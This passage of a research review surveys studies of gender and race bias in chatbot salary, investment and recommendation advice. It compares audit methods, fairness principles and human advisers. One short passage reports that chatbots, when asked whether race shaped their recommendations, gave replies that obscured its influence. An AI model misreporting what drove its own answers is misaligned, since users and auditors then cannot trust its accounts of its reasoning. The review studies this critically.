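Studies of English have found that women use more hedges ("maybe", "I think"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), expressive adjectives ("lovely") and words such as "we" and "our" than men do. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, tested whether such features change what a model writes. They had GPT-4 rewrite 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, once in a style associated with women and once in a style associated with men.

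The four models tested tended to write plainer text when the request was in the women's style, most clearly for emails and job applications. GPT-4's text was also less formal. Signing the request with a woman's or a man's name made no such difference. The researchers checked whether the models were copying the style of the request and concluded that copying could not fully explain the results.

They suggest that models may use style as a proxy for gender, partly because a small Llama model stored information about names and style in nearly the same places. But if a guess about gender had caused the plainer text, women's names should have had a similar effect. The models may have responded to the style itself, in which case a man who hedges would get the same plainer cover letter. If women hedge more, they would still get such letters more often.

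The effect is probably smaller in everyday use, because the rewritten requests combined several features that are uncommon in real requests. In the chats the study drew on, hedges appeared only about 5% of the time and tag questions less than 1%. The study examined documents that models wrote for users, so it does not show whether hedging changes the salary a model recommends.

### Stated and implied gender compared

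These studies used different models and questions, so it is hard to tell how much the type of signal matters. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared several signals directly in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They adapted the earlier salary, medical and legal questions and put them to GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They preceded each question with a first name, a stated identity such as "User is a Black male", or a real conversation with a Black or white American woman or man.

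In eight of the nine combinations of model and subject, at least two signals pointed in opposite directions on whether women or men got the better outcome. This happened with salary advice from all three models. For every $100,000 that a model recommended to men, women got the following:

| Model | Signal least favorable to women | Signal most favorable to women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $100 less | $700 more |
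| Llama 3.1 8B | $2,400 less | $700 more |
| OLMo 2 7B | $2,400 less | $400 more |

An auditor who used only one signal would have disagreed with the majority of signals on gender in 22.6% of cases. Names always matched the majority, but this is weak evidence that they are the most reliable signal, because the researchers used three lists of names that produced almost identical behavior and so carried a lot of weight in the majority. The results for real conversations are also uncertain, because they rest on only 50 conversations per group from each of two datasets.

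*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six signals of a user's identity on seven models. Each signal was tested in 24 comparisons, covering gender, ethnicity and age across eight tasks. Stating the identity in the user's message produced significant differences in 20 of the 24. Real conversations in which users did not state their identity did so in nine, and a name in the chatbot's standing instructions did so in only one. Answers can therefore differ between groups even when identity is only implied, but the study used just five conversations per group, so the topics of those conversations may have caused the differences.

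Audits that state the user's gender may therefore overstate the bias most users encounter. But names are not always a weak signal. Born and colleagues found their largest gap in Claude, using only names and pronouns. Neither of these comparisons tested Claude.

A stated identity may have more influence because it can look like a request for tailored advice. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) examined this for race in chatbots' recommendations of universities and neighborhoods. A student who writes "keep in mind, I am Black" may want the answer to reflect that, but one who mentions volunteering for an organization that mainly serves Black communities has not asked for this. In both cases, the chatbots recommended places with a larger share of people of the user's race, though the shift was smaller when the user only implied their race. Dialect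 alone had little effect.

When the researchers asked the chatbots whether race had influenced the recommendations, the replies obscured its influence, so users cannot rely on asking. Recommendations to people who gave no hint of their race also resembled those to white users, so a prompt without an identity cue is not necessarily neutral.

Stated and implied identity can have opposite effects. Haq and Saldías (2026) found in *Dialect vs Demographics* that models refused more requests when users said they were Black, but almost none when the request was in African American English.

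An audit that uses real conversations gives better evidence of what users experience, but any gap it finds is harder to trace to gender. In Tonneau and colleagues' test, adding a name or a stated identity lengthened the average prompt from 42 words to 48 or 49. Adding a real conversation lengthened it to between 182 and 288 words, and also changed its subject, tone and reading level. Even these tests are partly artificial, because the salary question comes abruptly and in the same words for everyone.

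### Reading and changing a model's picture of the user

Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it has inferred the user's gender. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers that represent the text. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as the user's gender, from those numbers.

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, trained probes on short introductions in which invented users stated their gender or left it out. They then applied the probes to longer conversations in which the users mentioned foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits stereotypically linked to one group. All three models tested inferred a gender from these stereotypes when the user had not stated one.

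Stereotypes sometimes outweighed what the user had said. In one example, a user said he was a man and then talked about hobbies such as clothing design, and Gemma 2 treated him as a woman. The researchers could correct such errors by steering, which means adjusting the model's internal numbers during a conversation. They used the probe to find the adjustment that would move the model's representation of the user towards the stated gender.

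Real conversations reveal much less than these invented ones, which could contain six stereotyped remarks in a row. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, the large model Kimi K2.6 scored 58.6 out of 100 at identifying users' gender from PRISM conversations, compared with 49.8 for always choosing the most common gender. Probes on two smaller models also performed poorly for most traits.

It is also unclear how much a model's guess affects its advice. Tonneau and colleagues studied this for race by asking each model to guess the user's race from the prompt. GPT-5.2 recommended $1,239 more when it guessed that the user was Black than when it guessed white, while the race the prompt was meant to signal changed the amount by only $238. But OLMo 2 never guessed that users writing in African American English were Black, even though the dialect changed its advice more than it changed the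 other models' advice.

The same could be true of gender. If a model recommends a lower salary because it has inferred that the user is a woman, steering that inference might close the gap, but steering might do nothing if the model is responding directly to a topic or hedged wording. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* tested a simpler remedy, telling models not to base their advice on any user characteristics, but this worked only for political questions.

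### Memory as a gender cue

Chatbots with a memory feature save notes about the user and add them to later prompts. A remark in one conversation can affect salary advice in another, even after the user has forgotten it. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined 2,050 changes to real ChatGPT memories and found that users had explicitly requested only 84 of them (4%).

How much a saved note affects the advice may depend on the developer's instructions. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how models use long-term memory, includes one set of instructions that tells the model to ignore memories unless it needs them to answer correctly, and another that tells it to personalize every response. An audit of the same model could find different gender gaps under each set.

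Users do not necessarily want more personalization. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to their own questions, and some of the answers drew on their stored memories. They did not consistently prefer the answers that used memories, and they rated more aggressive personalization less favorably. Automatic evaluators chose the personalized answers more often than the users did, so a developer who relied on them could build a chatbot that uses personal details more than people like.

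Tonneau and colleagues came close to testing memory as a gender cue by presenting names and stated identities as saved notes. However, they wrote the notes into the prompt themselves, and each note contained only a name or an identity. Real memories can combine a gender cue with other relevant information. For example, a note that the user is planning maternity leave suggests the user's gender, but it also contains information that may be relevant to a negotiation.

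Testing a real memory feature is difficult because the auditor does not fully control what it saves. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes an attempt to give two ChatGPT accounts opposite political views. ChatGPT saved one persona's support for diversity programs on the first try, but it did not save the other's support for gun rights after 11 prompts stating it. It saved that view only later, right after saving another one. If the same thing happened in a gender audit, the woman's and the man's accounts would have memories that differed in more than gender, and the auditor could not tell which difference had changed the advice.

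## Does the gap come from the model or from what people ask?

A woman and a man who ask the same chatbot for investment advice can get different answers because the chatbot responds to their gender or because they ask different questions. The label effect is the change in advice that a gender label causes when the rest of the prompt stays the same. The author effect is the change that occurs because women and men write different prompts. Economists call these effects "supply" and "demand" respectively, because the model supplies the advice and the user asks for it.

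Paired prompts measure only the label effect, because the auditor writes one question and uses it for both genders. In real conversations, this effect is mixed with the effect of what people ask. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, separated the two for investment advice by having ordinary people write the prompts and then adding gender labels at random.

### Prompts written by the public

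The researchers asked 1,000 US adults to write three prompts each. In the first, people described their finances. In the other two, they asked how much to spend over the coming year and how to divide their savings between stocks and safer options. After removing answers that were too vague or seemed AI-written, the researchers kept the prompts of 952 people. One 25-year-old wanted to go out more without using up savings of about $80,000, and asked where to put money now that interest rates were falling.

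In what they wrote, men were more likely to mention stocks and investment strategies, while women were more likely to mention debt, their own gender and safe places to keep cash, such as credit unions.

GPT-5.2 answered the prompts in writing, and a smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, converted each answer into dollar amounts for spending and for four kinds of investment. When the researchers repeated the whole process five times for each prompt, the recommended share in stocks had a median standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. Most of that variation came from the advice, because converting the same written answer five times gave a median standard deviation of only 1.6 points.

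To estimate the cumulative effect of such advice, the researchers simulated 1,000 people from age 22 onward. Each year, each person drew a prompt that someone of similar age, income and employment status had written for the survey, then followed the advice. The simulation replaced financial details such as salary and savings with the simulated person's own. For example, when a simulated 26-year-old drew the prompt about going out more, the salary changed from $75,000 to $68,810 and the savings from $80,000 to $24,380, but the monthly rent of $1,700 and the wish to go out more stayed the same. The author effect therefore can't come from women reporting lower salaries or smaller savings, but it can still come from the debts, worries and goals they mention and from how they word the question.

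### Adding gender labels at random

About 17% of the prompts revealed the writer's gender, for instance by mentioning being a wife or mother. The researchers set these aside and used the other 83%. Each time the simulation drew one, it added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at the beginning, chosen at random. A prompt by a woman was therefore as likely to carry a man's label as a woman's. For each simulated person i at age t, up to retirement, the researchers then estimated

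Y(i,t) = β_D × FemaleAuthor(i,t) + β_S × FemaleLabel(i,t) + δ(i,t) + ε(i,t)

Y is the recommended change in the share of savings held in diversified stock funds, which spread money over many companies. FemaleAuthor is 1 if a woman wrote the prompt and 0 if a man did, and FemaleLabel is 1 if the label was "I am a woman" and 0 if it was "I am a man". The term δ limits the comparison to people of similar age, income and employment status, and ε is the variation the other terms don't explain. β_D (D for demand) is the effect of the author's gender, and β_S (S for supply) is the effect of the label.

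The researchers used the change in the share rather than the share itself because GPT-5.2 rarely advised people to rearrange what they already owned, so most of a simulated person's portfolio in any year came from earlier advice and market movements.

The author effect was −0.96 percentage points and the label effect was −0.54. The table shows the resulting difference for each combination of author and label, relative to a prompt written by a man and labeled as a man's.

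| | Label "I am a man" | Label "I am a woman" |
|---|---|---|
| **Written by a man** | 0 | −0.54 |
| **Written by a woman** | −0.96 | −1.50 |

For someone with $100,000 in savings, the full difference of 1.50 percentage points means $1,500 less in stock funds after one year's advice. Of this, $960 is due to who wrote the prompt and $540 to the label.

Choukhmane and colleagues summarize this as two-thirds demand and one-third supply, but this split is imprecise. Each effect has a standard error of 0.15 points, so the label's share could plausibly range from about 22% to 50%. The equation also assumes that a female label has the same effect on the advice whether a woman or a man wrote the prompt.

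The researchers assigned the labels at random, so the label must have caused the 0.54-point difference. They could not assign authors a gender, so the gap between female and male authors may reflect other differences between the women and men in the survey, such as family situation or knowledge of finance.

The author effect may include some of the model's response to gender, because removing explicit statements of gender leaves writing style and other hints in place. In *Implicit bias in LLMs*, Etgar, Oestreicher-Singer and Yahav found that GPT-4 gave more cautious and more patronizing advice when the only hint of gender was a stereotypically female profession. If a woman in the survey mentioned being a nurse and GPT-5.2 responded the same way, the regression would count the difference as part of the author effect. The model's contribution could therefore be larger than one-third.

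### What paired prompts would have missed

The researchers repeated the analysis for riskier investments and for race, with labels such as "I am Black". All figures are in percentage points of savings.

| Recommended change in | Comparison | Author effect | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversified stock funds | Women vs. men | −0.96 | −0.54 |
| Individual stocks, crypto and other risky assets | Women vs. men | −0.19 | 0.01 |
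| Diversified stock funds | Black vs. white | 0.66 | 0.03 |
| Diversified stock funds | Asian vs. white | −0.65 | −0.16 |

An auditor who used only paired prompts would have found the 0.54-point label effect for stock funds but missed the larger author effect. For individual stocks and crypto, the same auditor would have found no effect, although women's prompts led to holdings that were 0.19 points smaller. That difference is not trivial, because these assets made up only about 1% of the recommended portfolios.

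For race, neither label effect was distinguishable from zero. An audit using only paired prompts would have found that GPT-5.2 gave nearly the same investment advice regardless of race, but the prompts that Black, white and Asian people actually wrote led to different advice. Choukhmane and colleagues add that developers' safeguards are designed to catch sentences like "I am Black", so a name or a dialect might still have had an effect.

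The results for saving are too imprecise to be useful. The female label lowered the recommended saving rate by 1.76 percentage points of income, but the standard error was 1.64, so the true effect could be zero or a reduction of nearly 5 points.

Comparing the answers that women and men get to their own questions would show the whole gap, but not how much of it a developer could remove by making the model ignore gender. A model that ignored gender completely would have no label effect, but women and men would still get different advice if they asked different questions.

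The same design would work for salary advice, though none of the salary audits described earlier used it. Women and men would each write their own question about the same job offer, and the auditor would add the labels at random. If women more often asked whether the offer was fair and men more often asked how to raise it, the author effect could be much larger than any gap found with paired prompts.

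### Why the split does not explain the wealth gap

The study's most quoted result comes from a separate simulation without labels. The researchers ran the 1,000 lives once using only men's prompts and once using only women's, with the same pay changes, job losses and market returns each time. Following the advice on women's prompts left people with 4.1% less wealth at age 60, or about $60,000. They had saved almost the same amount, but the share they held in stocks was on average 2.94 percentage points lower.

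*AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, an article by Vereckey published by the MIT Sloan School of Management, attributed about two-thirds of the wealth gap to how men and women wrote their prompts and the rest to the gender label. The paper itself warns against dividing the gap this way.

One reason is that the two simulations used different prompts. The wealth simulation updated the financial details in people's prompts but otherwise left them as written, and most did not state a gender. The label effect measures the response to a sentence that these people never wrote. The labeling experiment also left out the prompts in which women described themselves as wives or mothers, which the wealth simulation included.

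The other reason is that the labeling experiment measures how one prompt changes one year's advice, while the wealth gap builds up over nearly four decades, as each year's portfolio carries over into the next and returns compound. So the author's share of the gap need not be the same after 38 years as after one.

The 4.1% also doesn't measure harm. People with less in stocks end up with less money on average, but they also take less risk. The simulated people followed every recommendation throughout their working lives, which few real users would do.

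### One changed word in 33 models

*The Worth of a “Wo”* (Foltyn and Olsson, 2026) measured only the label effect, but in many more models. The researchers sent 33 models from five companies prompts that were identical except for the word "man" or "woman". The models advised women to put 1.8 percentage points less into stock funds than men. The gap appeared across companies, in older and newer models, and in simpler and more complex ones.

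Even a gap this small adds up over a long period. Suppose stocks return 7% a year and safe investments 2%, and a man puts 65% of $100,000 into stocks while a woman puts in 63.2%. If both keep these proportions for 30 years, he ends up with about $464,000 and she with about $452,000.

The 1.8 points are more than three times the label effect in GPT-5.2, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Choukhmane and colleagues measured a change within one year and used prompts from the public, which described the person's situation in some detail. Foltyn and Olsson wrote their own scenarios, and the gap shrank but did not disappear when they gave the models more information about the investor. Audits of salary advice found a similar pattern.

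Small audits will often miss gaps of this size. If answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 6.5 points, as they typically did with GPT-5.2, reliably detecting a gap of 1.8 points takes about 200 runs per gender, and detecting one of 0.54 points takes about 2,300.

This makes a third test hard to interpret. Quartz (2026) reported on a study by Swarn Chatterjee, Brenda Cude and Gianni Nicolini, who asked seven free chatbots for financial advice in August 2025. The prompts described a household headed by a white man, a white woman or an African American man. Some chatbots gave all three the same advice. DeepSeek recommended 30% in bonds for both white households and 75% for the African American one, while Meta AI recommended its highest bond share for the household headed by a white woman. Unless the researchers repeated each prompt many times, we can't conclude much from either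 the identical answers or the differing ones.

### Invented wealth in an audit from India

The largest gender gap in this area comes from India. For *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, Mahajan (2026) collected 31,734 answers from GPT-4o, an older model, to requests for financial advice from invented Indian users. The study reports that after the advice, men had 46.8% more "total resources" (wealth, income and savings added together) than otherwise identical women.

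That figure is weak evidence about the advice, because GPT-4o made up each persona's wealth, income and savings, both before the advice and after following it. The prompts gave details such as age, education and employment, but no finances. The table shows the averages, in thousands of rupees, for the part of the study that varied gender without adding caste or district.

| | Women | Men | Difference |
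|---|---|---|---|
| Before the advice | 165.4 | 264.7 | 99.3 |
| After the advice | 263.6 | 386.9 | 123.3 |
| Gain | 98.2 | 122.2 | 24.0 |

Four-fifths of the final gap existed before GPT-4o made any recommendations. The totals before and after the advice had a correlation of about 0.99, so the later totals mostly reflect the earlier ones. Women's totals rose by 59% and men's by 46%, although men gained more in rupees.

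The gap also depends heavily on age. For personas aged 18, 25 and 30, GPT-4o assumed about the same starting resources for both genders, with very slightly more for women. At 70, it assumed that men had 362,300 rupees more. This difference is an assumption about the user, not a recommendation, and could be either a fair guess about who owns property among older Indians or a stereotype.

Age may also explain another finding in the study. When the prompts named the user's district, the gap after the advice fell to 7.9%. Mahajan concludes that the model relies more on gender without this information, but all the personas with a district were 25 years old. Among 25-year-olds without a district, the gap was only 3.6%, so there is no sign that naming a district reduced it.

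The text of the answers is better evidence about the advice itself. GPT-4o brought up loans, credit or debt with 28.8% of women and 20.5% of men, and family members or dependents with 12.8% of women and 8.5% of men. It mentioned savings and investment products to almost everyone. An LLM judge found that women were more often given suggestions such as home-based work and self-help groups, while men were more often given suggestions about investing and professional networking. The judge classed well over 90% of the pairs as biased. That high rate calls for caution because OpenAI's researchers found that a judge that is shown which answer went to a woman will label almost any difference harmful.

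Mahajan's audit shows what can happen when a prompt leaves out facts that the advice depends on. If a chatbot assumes an older woman has little money, it may recommend safer products to her. It could avoid this by asking how much money she has.

### How human advisers compare

Human advisers show a label effect too. In *Gender Differences in Pension Investment*, Curi, Dibiasi and colleagues (2026) gave pension advisers in northern Italy descriptions of a 25-year-old client that were identical except for gender. The advisers were 22 percentage points less likely to recommend a stock-focused portfolio to a woman. The researchers roughly estimate that women who followed such recommendations would retire with 13.4% less in their pension fund than identical men.

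These figures are not directly comparable, so they do not show that people are more biased than chatbots. The 22 points are a difference in how often advisers recommended a type of portfolio, while the 1.8 points in Foltyn and Olsson's study are a difference in the share of money in stocks. The 13.4% comes from the client's gender alone, while the 4.1% in the simulation of GPT-5.2's advice comes mainly from prompts that never stated a gender.

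The Italian advisers worked for fixed fees, so commissions can't explain the gap. They also didn't report believing that female clients knew less about finance or were less willing to take risks. The researchers told a random half of the advisers that an earlier pilot had found a gender bias in such recommendations, then gave every adviser a second client of the same gender as the first. The gap disappeared among the advisers who had been told about the bias and stayed the same among the others.

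At the end of the survey, the researchers told all the advisers about this. Over the next five months, the gender gap in real clients' choices was about 60% smaller than in the five months before, and no such drop had occurred in earlier years. A reminder may not work as well on a chatbot, since telling models to ignore users' characteristics mostly failed in the test described earlier.

In real meetings, as in real chats, it is hard to separate the adviser's influence from the client's. *Gender Differences in Financial Advice* (Bucher-Koenen, Hackethal and colleagues, 2025) studied the minutes of about 27,000 meetings between advisers and clients. Advisers recommended funds with higher fees to women, even after the researchers accounted for the funds' risk, and gave women rebates on the upfront charge less often. Women also said they preferred to delegate financial decisions, which could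 have influenced what advisers offered them. The researchers attribute the pattern to stereotyping, partly because women with more financial aptitude turned down the recommendations more often, while men with more aptitude did not.

### Should a model correct for what people ask?

The obvious remedy for a label effect is to train the model to give the same advice whatever gender the user states, though this leaves open whether some label effects are justified. The remedy for an author effect is less clear. Choukhmane and colleagues leave it to companies and regulators to decide whether advice should mirror, amplify or reduce the differences in what people ask.

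There is a good case for leaving many of these differences alone. Someone who writes about credit card debt should probably pay it off before buying stocks, and someone who can't bear losses should hold fewer stocks. GPT-5.2 recommended putting about 2 percentage points less in stocks when a prompt mentioned the writer's attitude to risk, and about 1 point less when it mentioned financial hardship. If women mention debt more often because they have more of it, ignoring what they wrote would make the model's advice to them worse.

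The case for correcting is stronger when people leave something out because they do not know it matters. A person who asks only about savings accounts may have decided against stocks or may never have heard of an index fund. The survey offers some evidence that people's prompts may have reflected what they knew as well as what they wanted. People who got at least one of five financial literacy questions wrong also received advice that led to 4.1% less wealth at 60, mainly because the model recommended fewer stocks.

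Raising the recommended stock share by a percentage point or two for every woman would be a poor correction. The model would have to infer each user's gender and act on it, which would deliberately create a label effect. The correction would also give the wrong advice to a woman whose question already resembled a typical man's, and it wouldn't help a man who asked only about savings accounts.

The model could instead ask every user for missing details, such as debts, goals and tolerance for losses, before recommending anything, and mention the main options even if the user named only one. GPT-5.2 already does something like this with emergency funds and other ready cash, which came up in 84% of its answers but only 6% of people's prompts. In *Unintended Discrimination in Financial Advice*, Hett, Laudenbach and Weigand report a similar remedy for human advisers, who rely too much on group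 stereotypes and too little on the individual client's preferences. Assessing each client's attitude to risk substantially reduced the bias.

Choukhmane and colleagues came close to testing this when they replaced people's prompts with a structured one that listed the person's finances and asked for professional planning. The advice improved in some ways. For example, it recommended smaller spending cuts after a job loss. But the researchers wrote the prompt and used it for everyone, which removes the author effect. It remains to be tested whether a chatbot that asks women and men the same follow-up questions would narrow the gap, or whether women's and men's answers would differ as much as their prompts did.

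## When is a difference in advice unfair?

To call a difference between the answers to paired prompts unfair, an auditor needs a principle for deciding which differences are acceptable. Researchers have proposed several, and the same chatbot can be fair under one and unfair under another.

Suppose 100 women and 100 men ask a chatbot what salary to request for the same job managing software projects. It recommends $130,000 to anyone with a computer science degree and $115,000 to everyone else, regardless of gender. Sixty of the men and 20 of the women have computer science degrees, so the recommendations average $124,000 for the men and $118,000 for the women.

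### Four principles

The simplest principle is that a system should ignore gender. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) calls this fairness through unawareness and defines it as not explicitly using a protected attribute, such as gender or race, in a decision. An auditor can check for it with paired prompts that state the user's gender. The chatbot in the example would pass with a gap of zero.

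This principle can fail because other details can stand in for the attribute. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers tend to buy them. If people of one race also buy more red cars, for reasons unrelated to how they drive, they will pay more without having more accidents. The insurer would need to take race into account to work out how much it can infer about a driver from a red car. Similarly, a chatbot that treats hedging as a sign of a weak case will recommend too little to women with strong cases if women hedge more for other reasons.

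Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, propose instead that a system should treat similar people similarly:

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) is how much two people, x and y, differ in ways that matter for the task. Mx and My are the probabilities of each possible answer for x and for y, and D is the distance between those two sets of probabilities. Comparing probabilities suits chatbots because their answers vary from run to run. Suppose a chatbot recommends $150,000 to a man in 70% of runs and to a woman in 50%, and $145,000 in the rest. One of the measures Dwork and colleagues use for D adds up the differences in probability for each answer and halves the total, which gives (0.2 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.2. If the two people do not differ in any relevant way, d is 0, so D is larger than d and the advice is unfair.

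That measure doesn't reflect how many dollars apart the answers are. For salary advice, an auditor could define D as the gap between two people's average recommendations, and d as the largest gap that the differences between the two people would justify.

The hard part is choosing d. Dwork and colleagues want it to be public and open to debate, and suggest that a regulator might set it or a civil rights organization might propose it. In the example, the $15,000 gap between degrees is fair only if the degree matters that much for the job. Satisfying the formula doesn't make advice good, since a chatbot that gave everyone the same figure would always pass. Dwork and colleagues therefore look for the most useful system among those that meet the condition.

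Counterfactual fairness, the principle that Kusner and colleagues propose, requires that a person would have got the same decision as a member of another group:

P(Ŷ_A←a(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_A←a′(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Ŷ is the recommendation, A is gender, X is the other known facts, such as the degree, and U is background factors that nothing else in the model causes. For a female user, the left side is the probability that the chatbot recommends y to her as she is, and the right side is the probability that it would recommend y if she had been a man.

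Counterfactual fairness changes whatever gender influenced as well as gender itself, whereas a paired prompt keeps the degree the same. To test for it, the auditor would infer a woman's background factors from what is known about her, switch her gender, and work out which degree she would have had as a man. If gender explains the whole difference in degrees in the example, about 40 of the 80 women without a computer science degree would have had one as men, and the chatbot would have told them to ask for $15,000 more.

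Nobody can observe the life a user would have had as another gender, so the answer depends on assumptions about how gender shapes careers. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that anyone applying the definition first has to choose which counterfactual worlds to consider. A world in which the user grew up as a boy is very different from one in which the chatbot merely believes she is a man.

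The last principle is equal average outcomes. A strict version, called demographic parity, requires the same distribution of recommendations for both groups. An audit would compare the advice that all the women and men who use the chatbot receive, given their real qualifications and their own questions, so it would capture both the author effect and the label effect. Dwork and colleagues show that equal group outcomes can still be blatantly unfair to individuals. For instance, a chatbot could equalize the averages by recommending too much to weakly qualified women and too little to strongly qualified ones.

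| Principle | What an audit would compare | Verdict on the example |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore gender | Paired prompts | Fair, since the gap is zero |
| Treat similar people similarly | People who are alike in ways that matter for the job | Depends on how much the degree matters |
| Counterfactual fairness | A woman's advice and the advice she would have got as a man | Unfair if gender influenced her degree |
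| Equal average outcomes | All women and all men who ask | Unfair by $6,000 |

A developer who satisfies one of these principles may violate another. Adding $6,000 to every woman's figure would equalize the averages, but the chatbot would then tell a woman with a computer science degree to ask for $136,000 and an otherwise identical man to ask for $130,000.

### College major, a permitted factor linked to gender

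Geiger and colleagues included college major in their audit because people typically consider it a legitimate factor in pay, unlike gender. Changing the major affected the recommended salary far more than changing the pronouns did. If women and men choose different majors, a chatbot that takes major into account will give them different advice on average, even if it ignores gender.

Differences in how well majors prepare people for the job cannot justify the gaps Geiger and colleagues found, because their prompts placed every candidate on a project that required expertise in the candidate's own major. The history graduate was as well matched to the work as the computer science graduate, and both had the same employer and job title. A better defense of the gaps is that computer science graduates may have higher offers elsewhere, which would strengthen their position in a negotiation.

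Counterfactual fairness is harder to satisfy. Kusner and colleagues prove that a system meets their definition if it relies only on factors that gender did not influence, but gender probably does influence a person's choice of major. They note that some variants of the definition allow certain factors that gender influenced. Without such an exception, a chatbot might have to ignore a woman's computer science degree when advising her on pay, which could cost her money and would not help women who were steered away from the subject. Counterfactual fairness makes more sense for a chatbot that advises teenagers on what to study.

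An auditor can avoid choosing between these views by reporting both the average gap and the part of it that comes from differences in major. In the example, men are 40 percentage points more likely to have the degree, which adds $15,000, so major accounts for the full $6,000 gap.

### Do models only predict what people want?

Born and colleagues discuss a possible defense of the different priorities they found in negotiation advice. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

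1. On average, women and men want different things from a job.
2. A user's gender is therefore evidence of what that user wants.
3. A good adviser emphasizes what the client probably wants.
4. So a chatbot gives good advice when it ranks flexible hours higher for women and equity higher for men.

Men and women may well differ in their average preferences, as Born and colleagues accept. But they cite a 2026 working paper by Amen Jalal as evidence that the gender difference in preferences for family-friendly terms shrinks when people see how much long-term pay they would give up for them. Some apparent preferences may therefore reflect missing information, which an adviser should provide. Preferences also depend on circumstances. A woman may want flexible hours because she expects to do most of the childcare, and advice based on that division of childcare could help preserve it.

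Even if the averages are accurate, gender is weak evidence about one person. Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men would rather have flexible hours than equity. A chatbot that recommends flexible hours to every woman and equity to every man gives the wrong priority to 40% of each group. It also turns a 20-point difference in what people want into a 100-point difference in what it recommends. The differences that Born and colleagues measured were much less extreme. To find out whether the models exaggerate real differences in preferences, researchers would have to survey women and men about the same 25 terms and compare the gaps with those in the models' advice.

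Economists use the term "statistical discrimination" for applying a group average to someone whose own preferences are unknown. Unlike prejudice, it can rest on accurate beliefs about the group. Born and colleagues argue that the ethical concern remains even when those beliefs are accurate, because the user has revealed nothing about her own preferences.

The practice can be discrimination without being wrong, since people sometimes have to act on averages. A lender, for example, cannot rely on applicants to say whether they will repay. But a chatbot can ask a user whether she wants flexible hours, and she has no reason to mislead it. If it guesses from gender instead, it avoids asking one question but guesses wrong about users who differ from the average for their gender.

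The defense also does little to explain the salary gap. A woman may prefer flexible hours to equity, but few people would prefer lower pay for the same job on the same terms. Anyone defending a lower salary recommendation for women would have to argue that asking for more is riskier for them or that they are less willing to take the risk.

Parental leave is a harder case, because a pregnant woman has a good reason to negotiate for it and a chatbot that ignored her pregnancy would serve her badly. But the relevant fact is that she is expecting a child, which she can tell the chatbot. If the chatbot relies on gender instead, it may recommend leave to a woman whose children have grown up and fail to mention it to a man who is about to become a father. Born and colleagues object only to emphasizing leave or childcare for women on the basis of gender alone, not to giving advice about them. In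 an open-ended answer, a chatbot could mention leave to everyone by adding one sentence.

### When a difference is relevant

Ignoring identity also has drawbacks. Kantharuban and colleagues argue that a chatbot that always ignored it would give worse service to people who do not fit its default assumptions. In their test, users who were not white had to reveal more about themselves to get equally tailored recommendations. They conclude that chatbots should use a person's identity when that person wants them to, and disclose that they are using it.

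Personalization can still go wrong when the user invites it, because the advice may offer a very narrow set of options. When users stated that they were Black, Llama 3.1 70B recommended neighborhoods that were home to only 7.8% of the Black population of the cities concerned. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figure was over 50%.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue more broadly for treating groups differently where the difference is relevant. They reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that a model could do well on 32 of them by treating all groups the same. Such a model would get some facts wrong. Claude, for example, answered that military fitness requirements were the same for men and women.

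Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In each set, half of the questions call for distinguishing between two groups and half call for treating them alike. They scored models in two ways:

- **Difference awareness** is the share of the questions calling for a distinction on which the model picks the right group.
- **Contextual awareness** is the number of those correct distinctions divided by the same number plus the distinctions the model makes where it should make none.

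GPT-4o scored at least 0.97 out of 1 on two popular fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on these measures. Telling models to be unbiased lowered their difference awareness in nearly every case. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither gender was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences also led them to make more distinctions where none were appropriate.

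A newer model also tended towards equal treatment. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) asked GPT-5.5 the questions in 22 ways. When the model was asked which of two assumptions about people would be more harmful, its difference awareness was only 0.14 to 0.40, depending on the prompt, but its contextual awareness was at least 0.95. This means it missed most of the warranted distinctions, though it seldom made an unwarranted one.

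Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suggest that models use equal treatment as a shortcut when they have to decide simultaneously whether a group difference is relevant and how to answer the question. They had ten models make these decisions one at a time, starting with relevance. This produced the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. However, giving a model the correct first decision did not always improve its final answer.

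These studies used multiple-choice questions about groups, and some of the "correct" answers, such as those on affirmative action, depend on contested values. The studies do not show how a chatbot should advise a user. But it is also sensible to decide whether gender is relevant before giving advice, and this will vary by question.

Medicine has some of the clearest cases in which sex is relevant to advice. A 50-year-old who asks which cancer screenings to get needs different advice depending on whether they have a cervix or a prostate. Identical answers would leave someone without a useful test. Here sex directly affects the medical facts, doctors can check the advice, and the patient benefits from the difference. A lower salary recommendation based on gender lacks these justifications. Even in medicine, the chatbot may do better to ask which organs the person has, since a trans man may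 need cervical screening.

### If employers penalize women for asking

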